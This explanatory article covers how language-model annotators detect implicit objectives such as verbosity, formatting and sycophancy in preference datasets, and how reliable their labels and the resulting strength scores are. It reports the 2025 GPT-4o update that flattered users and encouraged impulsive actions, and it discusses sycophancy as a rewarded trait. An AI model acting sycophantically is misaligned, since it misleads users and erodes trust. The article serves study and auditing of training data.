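# AI annotators that detect implicit objectives in preference data: how they work and how far their labels can be trusted

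## What is an implicit objective, and why ask an AI to find it?

Developers of chat assistants learn about their models by having people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one. They store each comparison as a preference pair, which contains the prompt, both responses and the choice, but usually not the reason for it. An implicit objective is a property that the recorded choices favour although nobody wrote it down as the criterion, such as being longer, more polite or quicker to agree with the user. One way to look for implicit objectives is to ask a second language model which response in each pair is longer or more polite, and check how often its answers match the recorded choices.

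*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an open-source toolkit for this kind of analysis, shows how several models explain the acronym HTTP. All of them get it right, but an OpenAI model answers very briefly, while Claude and Mistral models add bold text and emojis, and the Claude model gives the longest answer. Suppose a person compares two correct answers like these, one a single plain line and the other a long reply with bullet points and bold, and picks the long one. Correctness can't be the reason, since both answers are correct. She may have wanted the extra detail, found the layout easier to scan or liked the tone, or she may have had no real reason. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) notes that 38.4% of the comparisons in one large public release of such votes are ties. On another dataset, AlpacaEval,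 human annotators agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time.

A single pair isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but thousands of pairs help somewhat. If the longer response keeps winning across unrelated topics, the choices favour length or something that tends to come with it.

Papers use "trait", "principle", "vibe" and "concept" to mean roughly the same thing as "objective". *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses the phrase "implicit objectives", but for what a model has picked up during training. Its method reconstructs these objectives from saved copies of the model rather than from a dataset of human choices. As with preference data, a language model scores the candidate objectives.

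### Where preference pairs come from, and where they go

The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website since renamed LMArena. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models, vote for the response they prefer, and only then learn the models' names. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports around 30,000 votes from the site's first month. Findeis compares the set-up to a blind taste test, in which voters never have to define what a good model is. This is an advantage for tasks like creative writing, which have no answer key. The drawback is that the leaderboard shows which models people prefer but not why.

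Research groups and companies also recruit people to compare responses. The MultiPref dataset has about 10,000 pairs. Each pair has two verdicts from human experts, two from non-experts, and one from GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so many developers now have language models choose the better response.

These records have two main uses, training and ranking chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a reward model, which gives a response a higher score the more likely people are to choose it, and then trains the chat model to write responses that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. Either way, the chat model learns to produce whatever the choices favour, whether or not anyone intended it. For ranking, a site such as Chatbot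 Arena turns wins and losses into a score for each model.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for drafting candidate objectives from preference pairs. It points out that neither reward models nor summary statistics explain the preferences in the data. It also cites earlier studies in which human annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical text over truthful text, which the people running those studies presumably did not want.

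### Two cases from 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began rolling it back on 28 April. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable responses, and the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

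Thumbs ratings score one response at a time, so these were not preference pairs, but the problem is the same. Nobody at OpenAI wrote "agree with the user" into the criteria, and the checks before release didn't catch the sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was off, but no pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, which measure the same user approval that may have made the model sycophantic. It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed, since OpenAI called its account an early assessment and several changes shipped together.

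The other case involves the LMArena leaderboard. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which was not the version the public could download. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

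The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second on LMArena, and fifth with "style control", a statistical adjustment for things like length and formatting. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. If length and formatting explained the whole gap, the adjustment should have pushed the experimental version much further down than fifth. The two versions may also differ in ability, or in aspects of manner that the adjustment misses, such as enthusiasm.

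Findeis and colleagues later used the published comparisons to describe how the two versions differ in manner. They gave the same prompts to the public version and had an AI label which response in each pair showed a given trait more. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experimental version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for using more bold and italics, and −0.75 for being more concise. These scores measure how the two models differ, not what voters rewarded. In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024, voters' choices aligned much more weakly with such traits, at 0.17 for structured formatting and 0.16 for verbosity. One plausible explanation is that tuning a model hard for human preference exaggerates a mild lean in the votes, though Meta's announcement doesn't describe how it tuned the experimental version.

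### Why a language model does the reading

Sometimes a plain text search is enough to find an implicit objective. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an investigation into why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Staff compared training outputs that contained one of those words with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This was an almost pure example of an implicit objective, and staff could find it because it involved specific words that a computer can search for.

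A program can count words and bold markers, but judging which response is more flattering, polite or confident requires a reader, and people can't read enough of the data. Checking even 10,000 pairs for ten objectives takes 100,000 judgements, many of them about long texts. A language model can make these judgements cheaply. Working with pairs also makes the task easier, because it is simpler to say which of two responses is friendlier than to give each a friendliness score that stays consistent across the dataset.

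A model in this role is called an AI annotator. For each pair of responses and each objective, it returns an objective label of "response A", "response B", "both" or "neither".

### Two jobs under one name

Researchers call this use of a large language model (LLM) "LLM-as-a-judge". The term is older than this use and covers two different tasks.

Zheng and colleagues popularized the term for the job of saying which response is better. Their judge saw a question and two answers and had to choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other, and this result did much to win acceptance for AI judges. The second job is to say which response shows a named objective more, regardless of which is better. In the HTTP pair, for example, reasonable people could disagree about which answer is better, but the one-line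 answer is more concise. A judge can label it that way without deciding whether concision is good.

A single analysis can involve both questions. When Findeis and colleagues examined MultiPref, GPT-4-Turbo's stored verdicts answered the first question, and a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the second by labelling each pair for traits. Combining the verdicts with the labels showed which traits GPT-4-Turbo favoured. Its choices aligned with verbosity at 0.38, close to the non-experts' 0.37 and above the 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert verdicts. It differed more from the humans on formal language, at 0.17 against their 0.10 to 0.13.

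Most of the published evidence on bias in AI judges concerns the first job. Three biases come up again and again:

- Position bias is a tendency to pick a response because of its place in the prompt.
- Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a tendency to pick the longer response when length is not the criterion.
- Self-preference bias is a tendency to favour text that the annotator's own model, or another model from the same family, wrote.

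The list is probably incomplete even for the first job. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) observe that earlier work mostly tested a small set of biases that researchers had thought of in advance. They looked for what drives judges' preferences in more than 27,000 response pairs without using such a list, but the preferences they explain are still overall preferences.

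How far objective labels can be trusted depends on how much of this carries over to them, which is an open question. A model's preference for long answers has much less room to affect its label when the question is "which is more concise?" than when it is "which is better?". But the annotator still reads one response before the other, so their order may affect the label, and it is still the same kind of model, with whatever habits it learned in training.

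Some objectives are also almost as broad as "better". One of the traits in *Feedback Forensics* is being more factually correct, and an annotator can't label that reliably without knowing the facts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results don't show how well current models do maths, but the label for such an objective can still only be as good as the annotator's understanding of the subject.

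### Agreement beyond chance

Testing any of this means comparing two sets of labels. The obvious measure, the share of pairs on which they match, can mislead because two annotators who ignore the responses will still match sometimes. Suppose each independently picks response A for 90 pairs out of 100 without reading anything. Both pick A in about 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) and both pick B in about 1%, so they agree about 82% of the time even though their labels carry no information about the responses.

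Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The numerator is how much the observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. The two inattentive annotators get a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means the annotators disagree more often than chance would predict.

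If two annotators choosing between two options would agree half the time by chance, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. The 65.7% agreement among AlpacaEval's human annotators gives a kappa of about 0.31, which looks much weaker than the percentage.

The chance level, $p_e$, depends on the set-up. Findeis and colleagues shuffle the order of the responses before the AI annotator sees them and fix $p_e$ at 0.5. They use this value because, if one annotator's A and B are shuffled at random relative to the other's, a preference for the first slot regardless of content matches the other annotator's choice half the time, however strong that preference is. They leave out ties, then multiply kappa by the share of pairs on which the objective separates the two responses. The figures for Maverick and MultiPref are based on this product, which they call "strength".

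Kappa has two uses here: comparing an AI annotator's labels with people's labels for the same objective, which tests the annotator, and comparing its labels with the recorded choices, which tests the dataset. A kappa of −0.6 between the AI's "is more concise" labels and the recorded choices would mean that people mostly chose the less concise response. The same kappa between the AI's labels and a careful person's labels for that objective would mean that something is badly wrong with the annotator or its instructions.

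## How do AI labels become a score for an objective?

Findeis and colleagues score an objective by comparing the AI annotator's labels with the recorded choices. In their main experiments, the labels come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An objective scores high if the labels usually match the recorded choices and if the objective distinguishes the two responses in a large share of pairs. The calculation is mostly simple counting, but a few choices in the procedure determine which objectives rank highest.

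### What the annotator sees

The prompt is short. It opens by giving the model the job of checking which of two samples to select under some given rules, and adds that the model is an expert at this. Then come the two responses, headed "Sample A" and "Sample B", and a numbered list of rules, one for each objective. The model has to reply in JSON, a plain format that a program can read, with one answer per rule and no other text. It has four possible answers:

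- "A" or "B", if the rule selects that sample.
- "Both", if the rule selects both samples and is categorical, so that picking only one is impossible.
- "None", if the rule doesn't apply to the two samples.

For the rule "refuses to answer the question", the model picks the response that refuses if only one does, "Both" if both do, and "None" if neither does. Verbosity is a matter of degree, so the model must pick the more verbose response even when both are long. The instructions rule out any other tie and add, "Vote for all rules, even if you are unsure." If the process fails, for instance because the reply isn't readable JSON, the program records the label as invalid.

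In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues used an earlier version of the prompt that allowed only "A", "B" or "None". When both responses in a pair were refusals, the annotator had to pick one arbitrarily or answer that a rule about refusals didn't apply to two refusals. The team's public code repository has a warning that the quality of these annotations recently improved, so scores from older copies of the software may not match newer ones.

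The annotator labels each pair without being told which response the person chose. A model that had this information could be biased towards labelling the chosen response as more polite or better organised. Leaving it out also saves money, because the same labels can be reused with any set of choices about the same responses. MultiPref has five verdicts on each pair, so Findeis and colleagues could compare one set of labels with all five.

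The template has no separate place for the user's question, so the annotator sees the question only if the stored text of each sample includes it. This matters a lot for objectives such as "more strictly follows the requested output format", which the annotator can't judge without knowing what format the user requested.

### Many objectives in one prompt

The standard list contains 40 objectives, and one prompt covers many of them at once, which means sending the long responses to the model far less often than labelling each objective separately. Separate labelling of 10,000 pairs would take 400,000 requests, each containing both responses. All the new annotations in the current version of *Feedback Forensics* cost slightly less than $150.

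The risk is that the answers influence each other. A model that has just answered "A" to several rules in a row may be more likely to answer "A" to the next one. Psychologists call this carry-over anchoring, and other researchers have observed it when language models give several labels in one output. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider their own results reliable enough. They hypothesise that anchoring is weaker when the model compares two texts than when it scores each one. Their hypothesis seems plausible, because a comparison gives the model less room to drift than a ten-point scale does.

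The program also shuffles which response goes into slot A before each request, then converts the answer back to the dataset's order. Gemini labels each pair once in the main experiments, although the toolkit can repeat the labelling and combine the votes.

### From labels to strength

The calculation starts with relevance, the share of pairs for which the annotator picks one response over the other:

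$$\text{relevance} = \frac{n_{\text{valid}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{valid}}$ counts the labels "A" and "B" but not "Both", "None" or invalid labels. Relevance therefore measures how often a property distinguishes one response from the other, not how often it appears. If every response in a dataset used emojis to the same extent, the relevance of emojis could still be zero.

Agreement is the share of matches among the pairs where both the annotator and the person picked a side:

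$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_{\text{agreed}}}{n_{\text{agreed}} + n_{\text{disagreed}}}$$

With chance agreement fixed at 0.5, Cohen's kappa becomes a simple rescaling of agreement, and strength is kappa multiplied by relevance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1$$

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the annotator finds that one response has more structured formatting in 700 of them. In 434 of those 700, the person chose the more structured response. Relevance is 700/1,000, or 0.70. Agreement is 434/700, or 0.62, which gives a kappa of 0.24. Strength is 0.24 × 0.70, or about 0.17. Similarly, in the sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the annotator found this objective relevant in 7,082 pairs, with a kappa of 0.24 and a strength of 0.17.

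There is a quicker way to get the same result. If every pair has a recorded choice, the number of relevant pairs cancels out, and what remains is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{n_{\text{agreed}} - n_{\text{disagreed}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

In the example, this is (434 − 266)/1,000, or 0.168. Strength is the number of pairs in which the person's choice agreed with the objective, minus the number in which it went against the objective, divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 would require the objective to separate the responses in every pair and the person to follow it every time. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues) had already ranked candidate objectives by correct minus incorrect labels, which produces the same order. The newer metric divides this difference by the number of pairs, so scores can be compared between datasets of different sizes.

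By the definitions above, a pair that the person called a tie is excluded from agreement but still counts towards relevance if the annotator picked a side. Ties therefore don't move strength towards zero. If people called half the pairs a tie and split 62 to 38 on the rest, the objective would have the same strength as if they had split 62 to 38 on all of them.

The metric names can also cause confusion. The toolkit's web app, Feedback Forensics, calls agreement "accuracy" because it treats the annotator's labels as an attempt to reconstruct the human choices. In the example, always picking the more structured response would match the human choice on 62% of the relevant pairs. The toolkit's code uses "accuracy" in the same way, but it has another metric named "agreement" that divides by all votes, including ties. In the example, that metric would be 0.434 instead of 0.62.

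"Strength" doesn't measure how strongly people preferred a response. Some datasets record whether a person preferred a response slightly or by a lot, but Findeis and colleagues count slight and strong preferences equally so that they can treat all datasets alike.

### Why chance agreement is 0.5

Researchers usually compute kappa by estimating chance agreement from how often each annotator picks each position. Findeis and colleagues don't, because their AI annotator never sees the stored order of the responses.

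Suppose the annotator ignores the text and answers "A" 80% of the time. The program puts the first stored response in slot A for half the pairs and in slot B for the other half, so the annotator picks that response in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of cases. The result is the same for any other percentage of "A" answers. The labels will therefore match the recorded choices half the time, even if the person always chose the response stored first.

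How much this matters depends on the dataset. Findeis and colleagues recomputed their results with estimated chance agreement. The Chatbot Arena sample and PRISM, a collection of around 8,000 conversations about controversial and value-laden topics, both store their pairs in random order. On both, estimated chance agreement was within 0.013 of 0.5 for every objective, and the five highest and five lowest objectives stayed the same.

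In MultiPref, by contrast, the stored order isn't random, and 77% of the recorded choices fall on the second response. Estimated chance agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 across objectives, and most scores moved closer to zero. The score for "is more concise" went from −0.29 to −0.06. The ranking changed less than the scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order).

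The estimate is wrong here because it attributes a pattern in the responses to the annotator. If the second response in MultiPref is usually longer, an annotator that reads carefully will usually label it as more verbose. The estimate counts this imbalance as a source of accidental matches, even though the annotator had no information about which response came second. The fixed value avoids this mistake, but it is only a baseline for labels that ignore the content and does not explain why the second responses won so often.

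The problem is much worse when the toolkit describes a model instead of human choices. In that case, the program replaces the recorded choice by selecting the response written by the model under study (the target). If the target wrote both responses or neither, the program skips the pair. The scores for the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick come from this method. A positive score means the target shows the objective more than the models it is paired with.

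In the comparisons that Findeis and colleagues ran across ten models, the target's response is always stored in the same position. Suppose the annotator labels the target's response as more verbose in 95 out of 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.95. One "annotator" always picks the first position and the other picks it 95% of the time, so estimated chance agreement is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05, which is also 0.95. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95), or 0, even though the model is obviously very verbose. If the annotator picks the target in all 100 pairs, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Findeis and colleagues found that kappa was either zero or undefined in all 400 combinations of ten models and 40 objectives. If chance agreement is fixed at 0.5, the 95 labels out of 100 give a kappa of 0.9.

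### How much of a score could be luck

A dataset is a sample of the comparisons people could have made, so a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. Findeis and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw pairs at random from the dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. They do this 10,000 times and calculate a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the resulting strength values.

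For the example with 1,000 pairs, the interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.22. With ten times as many pairs, it would be roughly a third as wide, which fits the published interval of 0.16 to 0.19 for structured formatting on the Chatbot Arena sample. The interval reflects only the chance variation in which pairs were included in the dataset. The bootstrap treats every label as fixed, so if the annotator consistently misreads an objective, the interval will be just as narrow around the wrong value.

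They also use a one-tailed binomial test to check whether each score differs from chance, as one might check whether a coin is biased toward heads. For a positive score, the test assumes that the true probability of a match is 0.5 or lower and calculates how likely at least this many matches would then be. In the example, chance would produce about 350 matches out of 700, with a standard deviation of about 13. The observed 434 is more than six standard deviations above 350, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For a negative score, they run the test in the other direction.

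A result counts as significant if this probability is below 5%, but that threshold is too high when testing 40 objectives. Even if none of the objectives were related to the choices, about four would pass on average. This is double the 5% error rate, because the direction of the test depends on the sign of the score, which gives each objective two ways to pass. Findeis and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 40 objectives, it falls from 0.05 to 0.00125. When they test 40 objectives on each of four Claude models, they divide by 160. Their charts show the scores that fail in grey.

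The correction makes small datasets much less informative. With 1,000 pairs and a relevance of 0.70, a strength below about 0.08 would not pass. With 10,000 pairs, the cut-off falls to about 0.025. With only a few hundred pairs, the toolkit will show many results in grey, but this doesn't mean that the annotators had no preferences.

The opposite mistake is easier to make with a large dataset, because very small scores become statistically significant. The test is based only on how often the labels match the choices in the relevant pairs, and doesn't account for how few of those pairs there may be.

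### What the relevance weight changes

Multiplying by relevance is the most debatable step in the calculation. When Findeis and colleagues left it out on the Chatbot Arena sample, "is more offensive" became the most encouraged of all 40 objectives, with a kappa of 0.74, ahead of structured formatting at 0.24. Yet the annotator found offensiveness relevant in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. Replacing kappa with raw agreement gives the same ranking, because kappa is agreement on a different scale, but loses the natural zero point that separates objectives the choices favour from those they go against.

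Ranking offensiveness first would badly misrepresent Chatbot Arena, where the two responses rarely differ in how offensive they are. Kappa is also easy to inflate when an objective is relevant in only a few pairs. An objective that is relevant in five pairs and happens to match all five choices gets a perfect kappa of 1. With the relevance weight, the score for "is more offensive" drops to 0.005, and widely applicable objectives rank highest.

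The table shows how relevance and kappa combine for some of the objectives in the same sample.

| Objective | Relevance | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| agrees with user even if factually incorrect | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| is more polite | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
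| is more offensive | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| refuses to answer the question | 0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| is more concise | 0.47 | −0.20 | −0.09 |

Politeness and offensiveness both have a strength of 0.01 after rounding, but for different reasons. One response was more polite than the other in 42% of pairs, and voters didn't care. One response was more offensive in fewer than 1% of pairs, but voters chose it about 87% of the time, which is too lopsided to be chance across 70 pairs. In some of these pairs, the user may have asked for something crude and the other response may have refused, and refusals lose about as heavily as offensive responses win. The result therefore may not mean that people enjoy abuse. A strength near zero can mean either that people are indifferent or that the question rarely comes up, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

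An objective's relevance depends partly on how it is phrased, and because the score is weighted by relevance, the phrasing affects the score too. Verbosity and concision are close to being opposites, and their kappas are nearly mirror images, at 0.16 and −0.20. But the annotator picked a side on verbosity in 96% of pairs and on concision in only 47%, perhaps because it answered "None" when neither response was short. The strength for concision is therefore not much more than half that for verbosity.

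Relevance also depends on which responses the dataset contains, so a comparison of strength across datasets mixes how often the responses differ with how consistently people choose between them. The objective "uses more bold and italics text" has a strength of 0.08 on the Chatbot Arena sample and 0.01 on PRISM, but its kappa is only 0.13 on Chatbot Arena and 0.35 on PRISM. PRISM's participants favoured the response with more bold text more consistently, but the strength is lower there because the two responses differed in this way in just 2% of pairs. Kappa is therefore better for comparing how people choose when the responses differ, while strength is a better guide to how much an objective could have shaped the dataset as a whole, which is closer to what matters for a model that trains on it.

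Findeis and colleagues weight by relevance because they think widely relevant objectives are more informative for many users. For those who disagree, the toolkit also reports relevance and kappa separately. The weighting is a reasonable default for describing the general style that a dataset rewards, but a poor one for safety, where the worrying behaviours are often rare. For example, "Suggests illegal activities" has a kappa of 0.41 on the Chatbot Arena sample but a strength that rounds to zero. The procedure in *Inverse Constitutional AI* goes further and by default discards any candidate objective that the annotator finds relevant in less than 10% of the data.

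Sycophancy has the same problem. If the labels are right, voters on Chatbot Arena preferred the response that "agrees with user even if factually incorrect" in about 65% of the pairs where the two responses differed in this way. Only 5% of all pairs did, so the objective gets a strength of 0.02 and doesn't make the top ten. A developer who wanted to catch the GPT-4o problem in advance, but read only the top of the list, would have seen the preference for structured formatting and missed the one for sycophancy.

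## Where do the tested objectives come from?

The 40 objectives in these rankings come from a list that Findeis and colleagues wrote by hand for *Feedback Forensics*, and the annotator scores only what is on the list. None of the 40 covers mentions of goblins, so a model that habitually brings them up could get unremarkable scores on every objective. A language model can instead propose objectives after reading the data, which can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. But this adds another step where the model can make mistakes, and lists from different runs are hard to compare.

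### A list written in advance

The fixed list of 40 objectives covers format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety, and reasoning. Findeis and colleagues compiled it from research into models' habits and annotators' biases, online discussions, and the output of two discovery tools, Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck. They favoured objectives that several sources mentioned, that had performed well in their experiments, and that they thought could be insightful, though some meet only two of these three criteria.

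Much of the list therefore covers problems that people had already noticed. The source Findeis and colleagues cite for "uses a more enthusiastic tone" is a Know Your Meme page about GPT-4o flattering its users, and the source for "uses more emojis" is a news story about Llama 4 Maverick. The list is also probably easier to label than an arbitrary set of objectives, because they favoured objectives that had performed well.

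The main advantage of a fixed list is that objectives such as "is more verbose" have the same wording for every dataset and model, so their scores are comparable. When a model instead proposes hundreds of objectives after seeing the choices, some are more likely to fit those choices by chance, so they need a second test on new pairs.

### Asking a model to explain each choice

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* runs this backwards. Findeis and colleagues start from the recorded choices and look for a constitution that would lead a model to make the same ones:

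$$\arg\max_{c} \ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ is the set of original choices, $p_M(c)$ is the set of choices that model $M$ makes when following constitution $c$, and agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets match. The constitution can contain at most $n$ principles. Without that limit, it could list the original choice for every pair and reach perfect agreement without explaining any of the choices.

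Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm approximates the best one in five steps:

1. Generating: a language model reads one pair, along with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". By default it does this with two different prompts. Many explanations fit a single pair, so most proposals are guesses, and the prompts influence which guesses it makes.
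2. Clustering: an embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the principles into $k$ groups. If $k$ is too small, principles with different meanings end up together.
3. Deduplicating: the program keeps one principle from each group at random. A good principle that shares a group with a bad one may disappear before anyone tests it.
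4. Testing: a language model labels the pairs for each remaining principle, much as in *Feedback Forensics*, so any labelling errors enter here.
5. Filtering: the program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that are rarely relevant, ranks the others and keeps the top $n$. This step needs no language model, but it can discard objectives that are rare and important.

The first step looks the least reliable, because the model has to find a reason for a choice that may not have had one. The later steps are meant to catch its mistakes. When Findeis and colleagues removed testing and filtering, performance fell in all four scenarios they tried. In the two where the choices went against the model's own preferences, the constitutions did no better than guessing. Removing deduplication lowered performance in two scenarios and raised it in the other two. The researchers suspect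 that repeating a principle can help when the model is strongly inclined against it.

### How well does a constitution reproduce the choices?

Findeis and colleagues tested each constitution by giving it to a language model and comparing the model's choices with those of a default annotator, which picks the response it considers best. They began with three artificial datasets of 30 pairs each, built from known principles. The first used preferences on which models should be neutral, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The second favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those choices. The constitutions clearly improved agreement with the preferences in the first and third datasets, and often closely matched the principles behind the data. The default annotator already did well on the second, so there was little room for improvement.

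The same problem came up with real data. On AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs, an annotator given a constitution drafted from 65 pairs did about as well on 65 new ones as the default annotator, which had no constitution. This is weak evidence that the constitution explains anything. Findeis and colleagues therefore flipped all the choices, so that the rejected response became the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with the flipped choices 66% of the time with a constitution and 27% without one. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for drafting and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance even with the constitutions GPT-4o had written.

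The gain from 27% to 66% on the flipped dataset is large, but an annotator that agrees with 27% of the flipped choices would agree with about 73% if it reversed every answer. A single instruction to pick the worse response might therefore do better than the constitution. The experiment shows that the method can find and follow preferences that the model doesn't share, but not that it can pick up subtle ones.

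The more interesting applications used less data. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, from 9 and 12 choices. They also wrote them for two groups of people in PRISM, each born in a different region. The first group tended to favour Mistral-7b, and its constitutions suggested that members liked concise answers. The other group disliked Llama-2-7b, and its constitutions often included a preference for more detail. In each case, the constitution improved agreement with the choices of the user or group it came from but didn't transfer well to the other. Findeis and colleagues had too few pairs to set any aside for testing, so some of the improvement may come from fitting quirks of the sample.

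Findeis and colleagues used far more data to search for biases. GPT-4o-mini proposed and tested 400 principles on 1,000 pairs, and they then tested the ones that looked like biases on about 13,000 pairs. Choices on AlpacaEval matched "provides a numbered list format" 73.4% of the time, though that principle was relevant in only 12.2% of pairs. Choices on Chatbot Arena matched "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" 57.1% of the time.

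Read literally, this last principle suggests that Chatbot Arena voters picked responses because they were too long, which few people do. The annotator picked a side in 97.1% of the pairs, so it presumably applied the principle as if it said "longer". When a model proposes an objective, it also supplies the wording, which can imply a judgement that the data don't support.

### Looking at several responses at once

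*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that compares two language models by looking for differences between their responses, which it calls "vibes". A vibe is an axis with a high and a low end, such as formality. The tool runs three rounds by default. In each round, it gives a language model 20 samples in batches of five, and the model proposes axes.

A model that reads five comparisons together can look for recurring differences, whereas the first step of Inverse Constitutional AI handles each pair alone. Findeis and colleagues think reading comparisons together may help VibeCheck find more general objectives. But three rounds of 20 samples cover only 60, so a habit that appears in one response out of 200 will usually be missed.

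A panel of language models then judges the responses on each axis. *VibeCheck* looks for vibes that are "well-defined, differentiating, and user-aligned", and there is a measure for each:

- Cohen's kappa, for whether the judges agree with each other about the vibe.
- Model-matching accuracy, for how well the vibes identify which model wrote a response.
- Preference-prediction accuracy, for how well they predict which response people chose.

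Dunlap and colleagues computed these on prompts held out from discovery. They also compared the discovered vibes with differences human annotators had identified, which is a useful check because judges can agree with each other and still all misread an axis in the same way.

The tool picks its top ten vibes by how well they predict which model wrote a response. This method is better suited to comparing two models than to explaining a preference dataset. If people care about humour but the two models are equally funny on average, humour may not make the top ten.

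### Finding the differences before naming them

In both tools, a language model identifies the differences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a statistical model to find them and then a language model to name them.

They convert each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one from the other:

$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}$$

The result describes how the two responses differ, but no person can read it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, is therefore trained to compress the difference into a few features and rebuild it from those. It has 32 features, of which only about four can be active for a typical pair. Under that limit, the network can rebuild the differences well only if its features capture those that recur across the dataset. A feature's value is positive when response A shows it more and negative when response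 B does.

Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature has a large value and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this with five different samples, which gives five candidate descriptions. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to people's choices:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of the feature, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how the feature relates to the choice between responses of similar length. The strength metric in *Feedback Forensics* does not control for length, so if an objective tends to come with longer responses, some of its score can be due to length.

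The autoencoder doesn't use the choices, so a developer can use this method to see what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to label it. Participants in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. For Community Alignment, a single model was asked for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

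Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found objectives that few people would have listed in advance. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, apparently because the topic had little to do with the prompts. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect they found in that dataset.

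The features predicted preferences less accurately than a reward model that the researchers trained on the full text. The features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By the researchers' calculation, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so the results apply to more subjective requests.

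### Working backwards from a reward

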